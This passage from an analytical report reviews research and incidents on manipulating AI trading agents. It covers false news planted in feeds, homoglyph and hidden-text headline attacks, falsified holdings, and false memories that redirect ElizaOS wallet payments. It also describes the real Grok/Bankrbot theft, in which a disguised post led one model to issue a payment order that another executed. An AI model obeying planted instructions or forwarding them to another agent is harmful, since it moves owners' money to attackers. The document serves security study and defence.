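Wang and Saxena rewrote five of their strongest reports, changing one feature of the wording at a time. Removing the named source from the report of the chief executive's arrest cut its success rate from 100% to 0%, as did removing the words that made it sound urgent. Adding a phrase that called the report unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%. The length of the text made little difference. Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds more to how credible a report sounds than to the claim itself.

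This is the most striking result in the study, but it comes from very little data, with one stock per report and five runs per wording. Since the control runs never changed, a drop from five successes in five runs to none is unlikely to be random. The result shows that the wording mattered for that claim, on that stock and that day, but not how often the same edit would work elsewhere.

The edits removed information as well as style. One of the phrases that Wang and Saxena count as a source says that trading in the stock had halted, which would itself be evidence of serious news. One of the urgency phrases dates the arrest to that morning, which matters to a trader because the price already reflects an old arrest but may not yet reflect a new one. It would be reasonable for an agent to ignore an undated, unattributed claim of an arrest.

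Other results from the same researchers show that, with at least some models and events, a false report can succeed without the cues that the arrest report needed. A takeover rumour changed 78% of decisions, even though the published example of it states that it is unconfirmed. The SEC report that led the three newer models to sell named no source for its claim.

A claim's source did seem to affect how one of those newer models traded. When Wang and Saxena replayed old hoaxes, each under its original source, GPT-5.6 Luna sold on a fake company press release from 2000 every time. It held in 318 of 324 runs on the fake Associated Press tweet and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and 307 of those answers said the item needed confirmation. But the press release was about the company itself and the other two items were about national events, so the source may not explain the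 difference.

Studies outside trading disagree about which cues matter. Lu and Zhang labelled the same false articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure sites or the outlets most common in their collection. The articles raised the forecast probability by 21 or 22 percentage points under every label. Wang and Saxena take the contrast with their own experiment to mean that a trading agent considers attribution and a forecaster ignores it. But Lu and Zhang replaced one publisher's name with another, while Wang and Saxena deleted the words that attributed the claim to a person or other source. A forecaster might ignore a publisher's name and still react if the article no longer named an investigator.

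*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found nearly the reverse in models that read pictures of web pages. The outlet's brand and web address could change how credible a model rated an article, while the author's name and a sentence of attribution in the text mostly had no significant effect. The models only rated articles and did not place trades.

A model can also identify the more reliable source without relying on it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, along with each source's record of accuracy, then swapped the records to see whether the model switched to the other source. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records had no effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol, one of the models that Robinhood now offers, identified the better source every time and switched every time.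 Such a model could use a track record well, but a post from an unknown account comes without one unless the operator supplies it.

In most of Wang and Saxena's tests, the planted text came at the end of the news, under a marker that flagged it as adversarial. They later placed 12 of the strongest false events at the top of the news without the marker, as ordinary headlines would appear. On three stocks, the success rate against the GPT-4o-mini agent rose from 34% to 60%. The change of position may have contributed, since Zhang, Jiang and Lu found that the order of the evidence alone shifted some models' choices by about 40 points. The main tests are therefore more likely to underestimate than overestimate how often false information would succeed in a real news feed. Wang and Saxena did not report the same comparison for commands, so nobody knows whether the marker reduced the success of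 commands more than that of false reports.

### The agent rejects the wrong company but not an absurd claim

False reports about one company rarely changed the agent's decisions about another. When Wang and Saxena gave the agent reports that named Apple, Tesla or Amazon while it was deciding on a different stock, the reports changed 7% of its decisions.

That average comes entirely from four of the 18 pairs of companies, and the other 14 showed no changes. Reports about each of the three companies changed between 24% and 38% of decisions on Nvidia, and reports about Amazon changed 29% of decisions on Google's parent, Alphabet. These changes may be reasonable. Amazon buys Nvidia's chips and competes with Google in cloud computing, so a human trader might also react to news about one of these companies by trading another.

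The agent checks less than the 7% suggests, because it rejects a report that names the wrong company but accepts one that names no company. The two false facts that worked every time referred only to "this company" or its finance chief, and the agent assumed they meant the stock it was considering. Wang and Saxena reran both with the stock's symbol added, as a real post would need, and both still worked every time.

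The agent also seems to act on claims that make no sense for the company. Two of the 22 events concerned the US Food and Drug Administration's decision on a new drug. The 15 stocks include technology companies, two oil and gas producers, a carmaker and a streaming service, but no drug company. A false report of an approval still changed 80% of decisions, and a false report of a rejection changed 71%. Anyone who knows that Exxon Mobil produces oil has good reason to doubt that a drug approval would affect its share price. Wang and Saxena don't discuss this mismatch, but it is some of the clearest evidence of poor judgement in their data.

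### Did 240 other headlines dilute the attack?

A single false report can succeed even when the agent has many other headlines to read. Wang and Saxena added one fabricated item and 12, 60, 120 or 240 extra headlines to the news on Apple, Alphabet and Nvidia. They compared each decision with the agent's decision on the same news and extra headlines without the fake. The attack succeeded in all 60 runs.

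With 240 extra headlines, the exposure rate was about 0.4%. In the Bitcoin test, planted articles made up 69% of what the agent retrieved but changed only 27% of its decisions. The two agents differ in many ways, but the contrast shows that the share of planted text is, by itself, a poor predictor of how an agent will act. The Bitcoin articles were genuine reports with small edits, while Wang and Saxena's item made one dramatic claim.

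However, the added headlines were a weak test of dilution. They were synthetic comments on the wider economy, and Wang and Saxena drew them from a pool of only 12, so the largest feed repeated each one about 20 times. None of them concerned the company or contradicted the false report of an arrest, so a human who read all 240 would also remember that report.

The result shows that limiting how many items an agent reads from a feed will not stop an attack if the false item is among them. It does not show whether a genuine report that the chief executive was at work that morning would have prevented the trade. In Zou and colleagues' question-answering tests, planted texts succeeded less often when more of the retrieved texts were genuine. Wang and Saxena say that contradictory reports about the same company would be the stronger test, which they leave to future work.

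### Is the agent gullible, or just doing its job?

If the report of the arrest had been true, an owner who had told the agent to trade on news would have wanted it to cancel a planned purchase. The agent in these tests had no way to look for a second source, and nothing else in its input bore on whether the arrest had happened. The 100% success rate for this false claim therefore measures how readily the agent responds to unverified news at least as much as its gullibility.

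Several other results are harder to excuse because the agent traded despite evidence that its input was unreliable. The fake indicator panels conflicted with real indicators in the same input, so the agent could have caught them by comparing the numbers. The drug reports were implausible for every company in the test. The agent also acted on text that a marker had flagged as adversarial.

Testing the agent on matched pairs of true and false reports would separate the two explanations. If it changed its decision equally often after both, the rate on false reports would reflect its lack of any way to check them much more than its judgement. Wang and Saxena did not test their agent on genuine breaking news of the same kinds.

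It is also uncertain how much an agent gains by responding quickly to true news. In *Track or Follow?*, Feng (2026) compared a language model's judgements of genuine web news with the stocks' unusual price movements around the announcements. The correlation was 0.119, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in order. It fell to 0.023 when Feng counted price movements only from the first trade after the article appeared. Much of the news came out after the price had moved, and some of it just reported the move.

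Selling after true bad news is not reliably right either. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) reports that 31.2% of stocks that dropped on bad news fell by a further 10% within 20 trading days, while 47.0% regained at least half of the day's loss. For ordinary published news, an agent might therefore lose very little by pausing to look for a second source. Feng's later figure comes from an exploratory analysis, and it may not hold for rumours on social media, where a fast reader could sometimes trade before the price moves.

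## How much money does a poisoned agent lose?

An attacker who gets an agent to act on a false report chooses the trade, but whether that trade makes or loses money depends on how the price moves afterward. Suppose an agent has $10,000 of its owner's money, can borrow another $10,000, and would otherwise have stayed in cash today. A false report leads it to buy 320 shares at $50, for a total of $16,000. If the price is $52.50 a week later, the agent has gained $800, or 8% of the owner's money, and if the price is $47.50, it has lost the same amount. Both outcomes count as full successes in the attack success rate.

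A false report that makes the agent cancel the same purchase has the opposite effect. The owner misses an $800 gain if the price rises and avoids an $800 loss if it falls. The money lost to an attack is therefore the difference between two accounts:

loss = V_clean − V_attacked

V_attacked is the account's value after the attack, and V_clean is what the account would have been worth on the same date without the attack. An owner sees only V_attacked, which may well be higher than the starting balance. Researchers can calculate both values by running a backtest twice, once with the attack and once without it.

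For the forced purchase, the loss equals c − N × r, where N is the size of the order, r is the share's return while the agent holds it, and c is the cost of trading. Returns over a few days average close to zero, so an attacker who can't predict prices would cost this owner little more than c on average, but would also expose the owner to a good deal of extra risk.

The average loss would be larger if the attack replaced a trade that had a real advantage, or if other traders also believed the report. If other traders believed it, the price might jump to $53 before the agent buys and return to $50 once the report is found to be false, and the agent would lose about $900 on the same $16,000. The backtests described below leave out this price movement because they replay historical prices, which invented news could not change.

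### One day of altered headlines

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, measured what a trading system loses when someone alters the headlines about one stock on one day. Their system resembles the older news-trading programs more than a trading agent, because the language model only matches each headline to a company and scores its sentiment. A second model forecasts the next day's price from the last 50 days of prices and volumes, and a fixed rule combines the two signals:

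Σ = w_p × Δ + w_n × s̄

- Δ is the forecast rise or fall, as a fraction of today's price.
- s̄ is the stock's news sentiment, from −1 to +1, averaged over seven days.
- w_p and w_n are the weights of the two signals, which add up to 1.

The system buys a stock when Σ is above a set threshold, sells it short when Σ is equally far below zero, and otherwise stays in cash. In the simulation, it started with $1 million and traded the stocks of ten large US companies from February 2024 to April 2025. The simulation included commission and slippage, the difference between the price a trader expects and the price the order gets. With price forecasts alone, the system returned 7.9% over the 14 months. Adding sentiment scores from FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text, raised the return to 19.22%.

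The attacker changes a headline in a way that people can't see. One method replaces letters in the company's name with Cyrillic letters that look the same, so the model no longer recognises the company and the system ignores the headline. The other adds a clause about losses and layoffs as web-page text that the browser doesn't display but the model reads. An editor at a news site could make either change, as could someone who intercepts the headlines on their way to the system. Someone with only a public account could at most post an altered copy.

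Rizvani and colleagues reran the 14-month simulation for each day that each stock had news, altering only that day's headlines, for a total of roughly 8,000 attacks. The dollar amounts below are calculated from the $1 million starting balance.

| Result with FinBERT | Look-alike letters | Hidden clause |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines misread | 99.1% | 65.6% |
| Average change in return | −3.67 points (−$36,700) | −3.18 points (−$31,800) |
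| Worst case | −17.7 points (−$177,000) | −17.7 points (−$177,000) |
| Best case for the owner | +4.58 points (+$45,800) | Not reported |

In a typical run with look-alike letters, the system still made about 15.5%, so the owner would have had little reason to suspect an attack that had cost more than $36,000.

### How seriously should an owner take the 17.7 points?

Rizvani and colleagues describe the worst case as a cut in annual returns, but the simulation covers 14 months. The annualized return fell from about 16.3% to 1.3%, a drop of 15 percentage points.

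The attacker would also have needed to choose the right day. Altering Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024 produced the worst result for the owner, but altering Nvidia's the next day produced the best, leaving the owner $45,800 richer. Nobody could have known this in advance, so the average is a much better guide to what an attacker could expect.

Both dates fall near the start of the 14-month simulation, which helps explain how one day could matter so much. A changed trade leaves the system with a different amount of cash, which changes what it can buy next, and the differences can keep growing until the simulation ends. Much of the loss may therefore come from later trades based on genuine news.

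The average loss is also surprisingly large. News about all ten stocks over the full 14 months added 11.3 points to the return, yet hiding one stock's headlines for a single day removed an average of 3.67 points, almost a third of that benefit. This may be because the clean run was lucky. If small differences change the system's return a lot, and the clean run happened to get one of the higher returns, then almost any disturbance would lower the return on average.

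To test this, researchers could make a harmless change on each day, such as delaying one headline, and measure how much the return moves. Rizvani and colleagues don't report such a control. Their result is good evidence that one altered day can change a year's profit substantially, but weaker evidence that the change would usually be a loss in another period.

### The same attack on nine other models

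Rizvani and colleagues then replaced FinBERT with nine other models, one at a time. The table shows five of them alongside FinBERT. The average change measures size regardless of direction, so it includes gains as well as losses.

| Model | Return without attack | Headlines matched to the right company after attack | Average change in return | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.8% | 88% | 0.5 points | −2.0 points |
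| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 50% | 2.0 points | −7.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 36% | 2.6 points | −10.0 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2% | 12% | 3.8 points | −15.0 points |
| FinGPT | 17.0% | 13% | 4.0 points | −16.0 points |
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 1% | 4.5 points | −17.7 points |

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, often detected the Cyrillic letters and still identified the name correctly. Its results under the hidden-clause attack were similar, with an average change of 0.7 points and a worst case of −2.4.

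Rizvani and colleagues note that the most resistant model did not earn the most on clean news. On their figures, however, a single attack would reverse the order. FinBERT's average return falls to about 15.5% after one day of headlines altered with look-alike letters, while o3's stays at 16.3% or more. The clean ranking is also not very reliable, because the ten models' clean returns span only 4.3 percentage points, and one day of altered headlines moved FinBERT's return by an average of 4.5 points.

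The losses for the nine replacement models should be read with some caution. For each model, the share of days on which look-alike letters affected the system equals, to one decimal place, the drop in the share of headlines matched to the right company. For GPT-5, both are 44.5%. Many days have several headlines, so two separate measurements would be unlikely to agree this closely for all nine models. The share of affected days may have been calculated from the headline errors, in which case it adds no independent evidence about trading.

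### Could someone alter a headline in practice?

Rizvani and colleagues tested whether altered headlines would reach a real system by checking four popular programs that collect text from web pages. Three of them kept hidden text, the fourth removed some of it, and none converted look-alike letters back to ordinary ones. Backtrader, QuantConnect and OpenBB, which people use to build trading systems, also did little or no cleaning by default. The researchers warned the maintainers in September 2025.

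The study also included a survey of people who work in finance. Of the 83 invited, 27 replied, mostly from asset managers and hedge funds. Fifteen called it "somewhat realistic" that manipulated news could mislead a model into a wrong trade, and nine called it "very realistic". About 70% said using AI for news-driven trading was at least somewhat common in their industry.

The software tests are stronger evidence than the survey because anyone can repeat them. The survey records opinions from a small group that the researchers selected themselves. In it, 16 of the 27 respondents said that data providers such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepare their news, which suggests that the attack is harder, because Rizvani and colleagues consider tampering inside such a provider unlikely. An amateur who uses default settings to collect headlines from websites is probably easier to attack than a hedge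 fund.

### TradeTrap: a month of false news and false records

In the system just described, a fixed rule limits the effect of a misread headline. Yan and colleagues tested agents in which the language model makes the trading decisions. In their TradeTrap experiments, they gave each agent $5,000 and let it trade about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index over October 2025. One agent was adaptive and chose its own tools, while the other was procedural and followed fixed stages. In each experiment, the researchers falsified one part of what an agent reads.

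| What the attacker falsified | Adaptive, clean | Adaptive, attacked | Procedural, clean | Procedural, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and social posts | 11.59% | 5.26% | Not reported | 5.83% |
| The agent's instructions | 7.81% | 0.89% | 0.91% | 0.57% |
| Records of past trades | 7.81% | 1.88% | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| Current holdings | 7.81% | 9.83% | 0.91% | −61.02% |

In the first experiment, Yan and colleagues replaced the news and posts about selected stocks with invented crises and breakthroughs but left the real prices unchanged. The adaptive agent earned 7.81% without a news feed, 11.59% with genuine news, and 5.26% with fake news. On a $5,000 account, it earned about $317 less with fake news than with genuine news, and about $128 less than with no news.

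Genuine news also made the adaptive agent take much larger risks. Its largest holding averaged 43% of the account, up from 26% without news, and peaked at almost 80%. At that peak, an 8% move in the stock's price would change the account by more than 6%, about the size of the whole gap between the genuine-news and fake-news runs. Yan and colleagues report no repeat runs, so one lucky or unlucky holding could explain most of the difference.

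The experiment by Yan and colleagues cannot show whether the procedural agent's fixed stages partly protected it from fake news, as they claim. The agent returned 5.83% while reading fake news. They describe this as close to its clean return, but its clean returns in their other experiments were 0.91% and 0.99%, about a sixth as much. They don't report a run in which this agent read genuine news. Access to news might have raised its return, as it did for the adaptive agent, or a few of its purchases might have been lucky. It had only 27% of its money invested on average, so those investments must have gained roughly a fifth in a month.

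The second experiment rewrote the agents' own instructions so that they treated good signals as bad and bad signals as good. Unlike planting a command in a news item, this requires access to the operator's system. The adaptive agent's return fell to 0.89%, and its trades rose from 47 to 391.

TradeTrap's simulations charged no fees or slippage. If each trade had cost $1, the attacked agent would have paid $391, or 7.8% of its starting money, and its small gain would have become a loss of about 7%. The clean agent would have paid $47. TradeTrap therefore probably underestimates the harm from attacks that make an agent trade more often.

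### A false crash and a false recovery

Yan and colleagues also took over the tool server that supplied the adaptive agent with prices and posts. The server returned real data until a chosen date and made-up data after that. The agent's log covers three days.

On 22 October, the server reported that Microsoft had fallen 61% to $200 and Apple 60% to $100. The agent treated the drop as a buying opportunity, bought five Microsoft shares and nine Apple shares for $1,900, and kept $739 in cash. The next day, the server reported prices of $520.54 and $258.45, and the agent sold everything to lock in an apparent gain of about $3,029. On 24 October, it mistakenly treated the nine Apple shares as still in its portfolio and decided to wait.

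The log records these trades at the false prices, so it shows how the agent behaved but not how much money it would have lost. The percentages imply real prices of about $513 and $250. At those prices, the 14 shares would have cost around $4,800, far more than the agent had. A real broker would have rejected part of the order or, if the account allowed borrowing, lent the owner the difference. The agent would not have made the $3,029 gain. Yan and colleagues give no final return for this test.

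They attribute the agent's confusion on the third day to the rapid changes in its data. This is plausible, but language models can also lose track of holdings without an attack, and a single log isn't enough to tell which was the cause. The agent's behavior on the first two days is easier to explain. It bought low and sold high, which would have been sensible if the prices had been real, and it had no reliable source to check them against because the server had also falsified the posts.

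### How false holdings emptied an account

The other two TradeTrap experiments targeted the agent's information about its own account. In one, Yan and colleagues periodically added invented trades to the agent's stored records, which showed it selling its holdings and buying other stocks. Both agents tested kept planning for a portfolio they did not have. The adaptive agent's return fell from 7.81% to 1.88%, and the procedural agent's from 0.99% to a small loss, but neither account collapsed.

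The last experiment falsified the holdings that the agents saw each time they checked, but left the true record, kept elsewhere, unchanged. The adaptive agent always saw a holding of zero for a certain stock, so it kept buying more. The market was rising, and the agent's return increased from 7.81% to 9.83%.

The procedural agent's record always showed that it still owned some shares, so it kept selling them. For example, if an agent owns ten shares and its record never changes, it sells ten and owns none, then sells ten more and is short ten, then short 20. The simulation allowed short selling, so the agent kept increasing its bet against a rising market. Its $5,000 shrank to $1,928.82, a loss of 61.4% (the results table gives 61.02%). At its lowest point, the account had fallen 92% from its peak.

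The same kind of false record therefore earned one owner $101 and cost the other more than $3,000. The difference came from the direction of the error, the rising market and the permission to sell short. The agents' designs may have mattered too, but each agent received a different false record, so the experiment isn't a fair comparison of the designs.

A real account would probably not have lost this much in the same way. The procedural agent's positions averaged more than six times the value of its account, and brokers normally require collateral for short sales and close positions when it runs out. The attacker also had to alter the software that reports the agent's holdings, so the 61% loss does not show how much an agent could lose from a false headline alone. The loss is still a good reason to check an agent's records against the broker's.

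All these results come from one month in which the market rose. If the stock had fallen, the false record that led the adaptive agent to keep buying could have caused its largest loss.

### Two months of forced buying or selling

Wang and Saxena ran the most direct test of how the result depends on whether the false news is good or bad. They gave their one-call agent $10,000 plus $10,000 of margin, then replayed two months of prices for six stocks. Throughout the period, they planted either false good news to make it buy or a false report of the chief executive's arrest to make it sell or stay out. Each order was based only on information available at the previous close and filled at the next opening price. After a false bullish report, the agent typically bought $16,000 to $17,000 of stock, about 80% of what it could spend.

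The table compares each attacked account with the same agent's account without the attack. Drawdown is the fall in an account's value from a peak to a later low, and the table shows how much the attack changed the largest drawdown.

| Stock | Forced buying: final value | Forced buying: drawdown | Forced selling: final value | Forced selling: drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +15.4 points | +$45 | −1.5 points |
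| Microsoft | +$503 | +16.7 points | $0 | 0.0 points |
| Alphabet | +$668 | +6.5 points | −$783 | −4.5 points |
| Meta | +$823 | +3.4 points | +$353 | −5.6 points |
| Micron | +$4,904 | +4.6 points | −$799 | −8.1 points |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | +0.7 points | −$670 | −4.7 points |
| **Average** | **+$1,309** | **+7.9 points** | **−$309** | **−4.1 points** |

Forced buying made money on five of the six stocks because their prices happened to rise. Micron accounts for most of the average, which falls to $590 without it. The owners still took risks they had not chosen. The Microsoft account ended $503 ahead, but its largest drawdown was 16.7 points worse than without the attack. An owner who needed the money during that drawdown, or whose broker closed the position then, could have taken a large loss on a trade that later recovered.

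Forced selling did the reverse and kept the agent out of rising stocks, so the owners of the Alphabet, Micron and Devon accounts missed between $670 and $799 of profit. But it also reduced drawdowns, because cash doesn't fall when shares do. On Meta, the false arrest report left the owner $353 better off.

Wang and Saxena conclude that the attack controls the decision, while the market determines whether the account gains or loses. The results support this, but the averages are much less informative because they cover only six stocks over the same two months. They can't be used to estimate how much forced buying would lose in a falling market, where the signs could easily reverse.

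The repeated attack is also hard to carry out because the agent had to keep treating the false report as true for two months, and a company would normally deny its chief executive's arrest within hours. When Wang and Saxena planted only one report, the accounts ended an average of $30 ahead after good news and $125 ahead after bad news. They consider both amounts minor compared with ordinary market movements.

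This looks very different from Rizvani and colleagues' average loss after a single day's attack, which would be about $367 on a $10,000 account. In their system, one changed trade could affect later ones for up to 14 months, and the money was divided among ten stocks. Wang and Saxena's agent traded one stock at a time for two months. The two studies therefore give no common figure for the cost of one false headline, and neither shows that a single false headline reliably causes a loss.

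### Who could profit from the forced trades?

To profit from a forced purchase, the attacker must also trade, because the money the agent loses doesn't automatically go to the attacker. If the agent buys 320 shares from a stranger and the price falls, the stranger has avoided a loss and the person who wrote the false post has gained nothing.

An attacker can profit by buying the shares first, publishing false good news, and selling after the agent's order has raised the price. This is a form of front-running, or trading ahead of an order that one knows is coming. The attacker can also sell directly to the agent, which is most useful to someone who wants to get rid of a large block of a rarely traded share. With false bad news, the attacker would sell the shares short beforehand and buy them back from agents that sell. All of these methods require a brokerage account as well as money, shares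 or collateral, which the attacker in Wang and Saxena's tests does not have.

An attacker would make very little from a single agent. In a simple model of price impact, each dollar of buying raises the price by a fraction λ. Wang and Saxena use a λ of about 10⁻⁷ for a thinly traded share. Their units are unclear, but if λ has this meaning, a $16,000 order raises the price by 0.16%. The agent pays half of this increase on average, or about $13 in total, which fits their estimate of $5 to $20 in slippage per attack. The effect would be smaller for the six companies in the backtest, whose shares trade far more heavily.

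Someone who had bought $16,000 of the same share in advance would make at most about $26 from that 0.16% rise, before trading costs. To make $10,000 from one agent's order, they would need more than $6 million of the share, and buying that much of a thinly traded share would move its price far more than the agent could.

Wang and Saxena estimate that front-running could earn an attacker roughly $10 per agent, so the attack is attractive only if many agents act on the same report. At that rate, an attacker would need about 1,000 agents, placing $16 million of orders in total, to make $10,000. Wang and Saxena did not measure this profit, and they don't know how many agents read any given feed.

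Some attackers may not want a profit. The attacker that Rizvani and colleagues describe only wants the victim to earn less, and could succeed without any capital. But like the owner, that attacker couldn't be sure a false headline would lose the agent money, because the resulting trade might be very profitable.

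## Has this happened outside simulations?

Attackers have stolen real money from agents that handle cryptocurrency, but the best-documented loss came from a false instruction rather than a false report. In these thefts the money went directly to the attacker, so the loss didn't depend on later prices, unlike in the backtests, where trades could win or lose.

A cryptocurrency wallet controls tokens on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Anyone with the wallet's private key, a secret number, can send the tokens elsewhere, and no bank can reverse the payment. An agent with permission to send payments can therefore empty the wallet in one step.

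### A false memory sends a payment to the wrong address

ElizaOS is an open framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and talk to people on social media. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, attacked an ElizaOS agent that answered posts on X and had access to a wallet. They asked it, in a reply on X, to send 0.001 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to another address, and it did. They did this first on a test network, where ether is worthless, and then with real ether.

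ElizaOS hides private keys from the model, but this made no difference because the model only has to call a plug-in that makes the payment. The researchers also marked everything from X as data and told the model not to follow instructions inside it. This worked until the owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel. ElizaOS stores past conversations and completed transactions in one database and shows them to the model later, so a new request for money resembled the earlier payment.

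Patlan and colleagues then used this shared memory for a less obvious attack:

1. On the chat service Discord, the attacker sends the agent a message containing a false record of earlier exchanges, and the agent stores it.
2. Later, a different user asks the agent on X to make a legitimate transfer.
3. The agent retrieves its history, which includes the false record and the attacker's address.
4. The agent sends the user's payment to the attacker.

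The user has done nothing wrong and has never dealt with the attacker. The researchers carried out this attack only on a test network. They also wrote a false entry directly into another agent's database, and that agent redirected a test transfer too. Writing to the database requires much more access.

They describe everything the model reads at one moment as its context:

c = (p, d, k, h)

- p is the user's request.
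- d is outside data, such as posts and prices.
- k is fixed background knowledge.
- h is the stored history.

The reply on X changed d, but the false memory changes h. This gives c* = (p, d, k, h ⊕ δ), where δ is the planted record. The request p is genuine, so checking who sent it would not stop the payment from going to the wrong place. TradeTrap's false trade records only misstated what an agent had done, while these memories combine false evidence with a false instruction about where to send money.

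### How often do false memories work?

To measure this, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated cryptocurrency tasks. The main part has 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attack cases. Trading accounts for 78 tasks and 390 attacks. In a typical task, the agent checks the price of ether and places a limit order that follows the recent trend. The remaining tasks cover basic transfers, digital collectibles and votes in online organisations.

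An attack counts as a success only if the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as buying a different token. This is stricter than the measure in the trading experiments, which counts any changed decision.

The researchers planted the same malicious content either in data that a tool returned or in the agent's memory. They tested each agent with basic instructions, with an added security warning, and with a rule to ask the user to confirm every transaction. All three versions marked retrieved material as data. The table gives the results on trading tasks for two of the four models.

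| Model and instructions | Tasks completed without attack, of 78 | Success of attack through tool data | Success of attack through memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 68 | 75.1% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4o, warning | 71 | 21.9% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o, must confirm | 11 | 4.1% | 43.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, basic | 74 | 0.8% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, warning | 73 | 0.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, must confirm | 61 | 0.2% | 35.9% |

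Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never obeyed commands in tool data, but with basic instructions it acted on nearly three-quarters of the false memories. A model's resistance to ordinary prompt injection therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will treat its own stored history.

Under the confirmation rule, which otherwise looks like the best of the three, GPT-4o completed only 11 of the 78 genuine tasks, probably because the simulation had no user to answer its questions. The false-memory attacks still succeeded 43.9% of the time, about three times its completion rate for genuine tasks. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did worse. It completed two genuine tasks, and 54.4% of the memory attacks succeeded.

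One of the benchmark's sample memories includes a false claim that approval was already given, which suggests how an attack could get past the rule. If the rule exists only as text in the model's input, other text in the same input can appear to satisfy it. A confirmation step in separate software would not have this weakness.

These rates apply to cases where the false memory is already stored and the agent retrieves it. Assuming retrieval is reasonable for ElizaOS, which puts past transactions into the model's input every time, but an agent that searches a large memory might never retrieve the planted entry. The benchmark also presents each memory as a summary relevant to the current task, which may have made it more convincing than the same text in a tool's reply.

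Additional training worked much better than warnings. Patlan and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on 2,199 cryptocurrency requests with false memories added and 3,000 ordinary requests. In a test on 31 single-step tasks, successful attacks fell from 103 of 121 (85.1%) to two (1.7%), and the model completed slightly more genuine tasks. However, the training and the test used the same general kind of attack on simple tasks, and an attacker who knew about the training could try something different.

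### How Grok's reply became a payment order

Bankr is a trading service whose agent carries out plain-language orders to buy, sell or swap tokens, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*. People can give the agent orders in public posts on X by tagging its account, Bankrbot. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the X account controls the wallet.

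One of these wallets belonged to the account of Grok, the chatbot on X. Grok replies publicly to strangers, so anyone who could influence the wording of a reply could send Bankrbot a message that appeared to come from the wallet's owner.

On 4 May 2026, an attacker used a post on X to take 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's crypto wallet. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reports that the post contained a disguised message, which Grok turned into a plain payment order in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as a valid order and sent the tokens to the attacker. The message did not mislead Grok about the market, and neither agent made a trading decision.

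Estimates of the loss vary mainly because outlets valued the tokens differently. CryptoSlate values the tokens at roughly $155,000 to $200,000, while BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values them at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer. The attacker quickly sold the tokens.

The transfer also depended on a membership token that gave a wallet wider transfer rights within Bankr. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found this token already in Grok's wallet, but BeInCrypto and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) report that the attacker sent it there as a gift. If it was a gift, Bankr had a second flaw, unrelated to language models, that let an outsider increase a wallet's permissions without asking its owner.

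Bankr had once guarded against this attack. Its developer, known as 0xDeployer, said that an earlier version of the agent ignored all replies from Grok, to prevent one language model from passing planted commands to another. Bankr left this block out when it rewrote the agent. The block was a fixed rule in code, so it worked without either model recognising an attack, but developers had to remember to include it in each new version.

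Bankr has since added a stricter block on Grok's account. It also pointed owners to optional controls, including limits on the API keys that outside software uses to connect and a switch that stops Bankr from acting on replies on X. The switch would have prevented this theft, but limits on API keys probably would not have, because the order arrived in a public post.

Optional controls also work only if the wallet's owner turns them on. BeInCrypto reports that nobody at xAI, the company behind Grok, administered the wallet. When a service creates a wallet automatically, safe default settings matter more than optional ones.

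0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the rest with the token's holders. The remaining 20% was worth about $35,000 at BeInCrypto's valuation. A group called the DRB Task Force disputed that the settlement was friendly. It said the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had obtained the attacker's personal details. The recovery is therefore weak evidence of what another victim could expect from a thief who stayed anonymous.

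### Fourteen more wallets, and a doubtful explanation

On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its wallets. It halted transactions and promised to repay all losses. Bankr did not give a cause in the announcement.

According to The Merkle (2026), Yu Xian, a co-founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, said the attacker had exploited trust between Grok and Bankrbot. However, Yu Xian's post, which The Merkle reproduces, gives Bankrbot's reply as the source of this explanation. AMBCrypto (2026) also quotes the explanation as if it were Yu Xian's own.

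Bankr uses that account for both company announcements and its agent's replies, so a language model may have written the sentence. Yu Xian added that the breach looked similar to the earlier theft from Grok's wallet, but this was an impression formed within a day or so of the breach, not an independent finding by a security firm.

Other evidence points to stolen keys. Bitcoinist (2026) reports that Austen Allred, a technology entrepreneur, lost the ether in his wallet but kept its other tokens. Allred said there was no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account, which suggested the attacker had obtained the private key some other way. Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets, create new ones with new recovery phrases on a clean device, and check their computers and phones for malware. That advice makes most sense if keys might have been stolen, though a careful company might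 give it before knowing the cause.

The Grok explanation also fits poorly with how Bankr described its system. If each X account controls only its own wallet, Grok should be able to spend its own tokens but not Allred's. Bankr had also just restored its block on Grok's replies, so the same attack could have worked on 14 other wallets only if that block failed and Bankrbot accepted orders from the wrong account.

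Stolen keys would be a simpler but incomplete explanation. Bankr had said after the first theft that it did not hold the keys to these wallets, and Allred's account does not explain how someone could have collected 14 of the keys.

The size of the loss is also unclear. The Merkle gives at least $170,000. Bitcoinist reports that three addresses linked to the attacker held $440,000, and that some users claimed to have lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet. It also reports that nobody had confirmed the total. The $440,000 could include money from other sources, so it doesn't establish how much the 14 owners lost.

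### Why a malicious prompt doesn't always mean prompt injection

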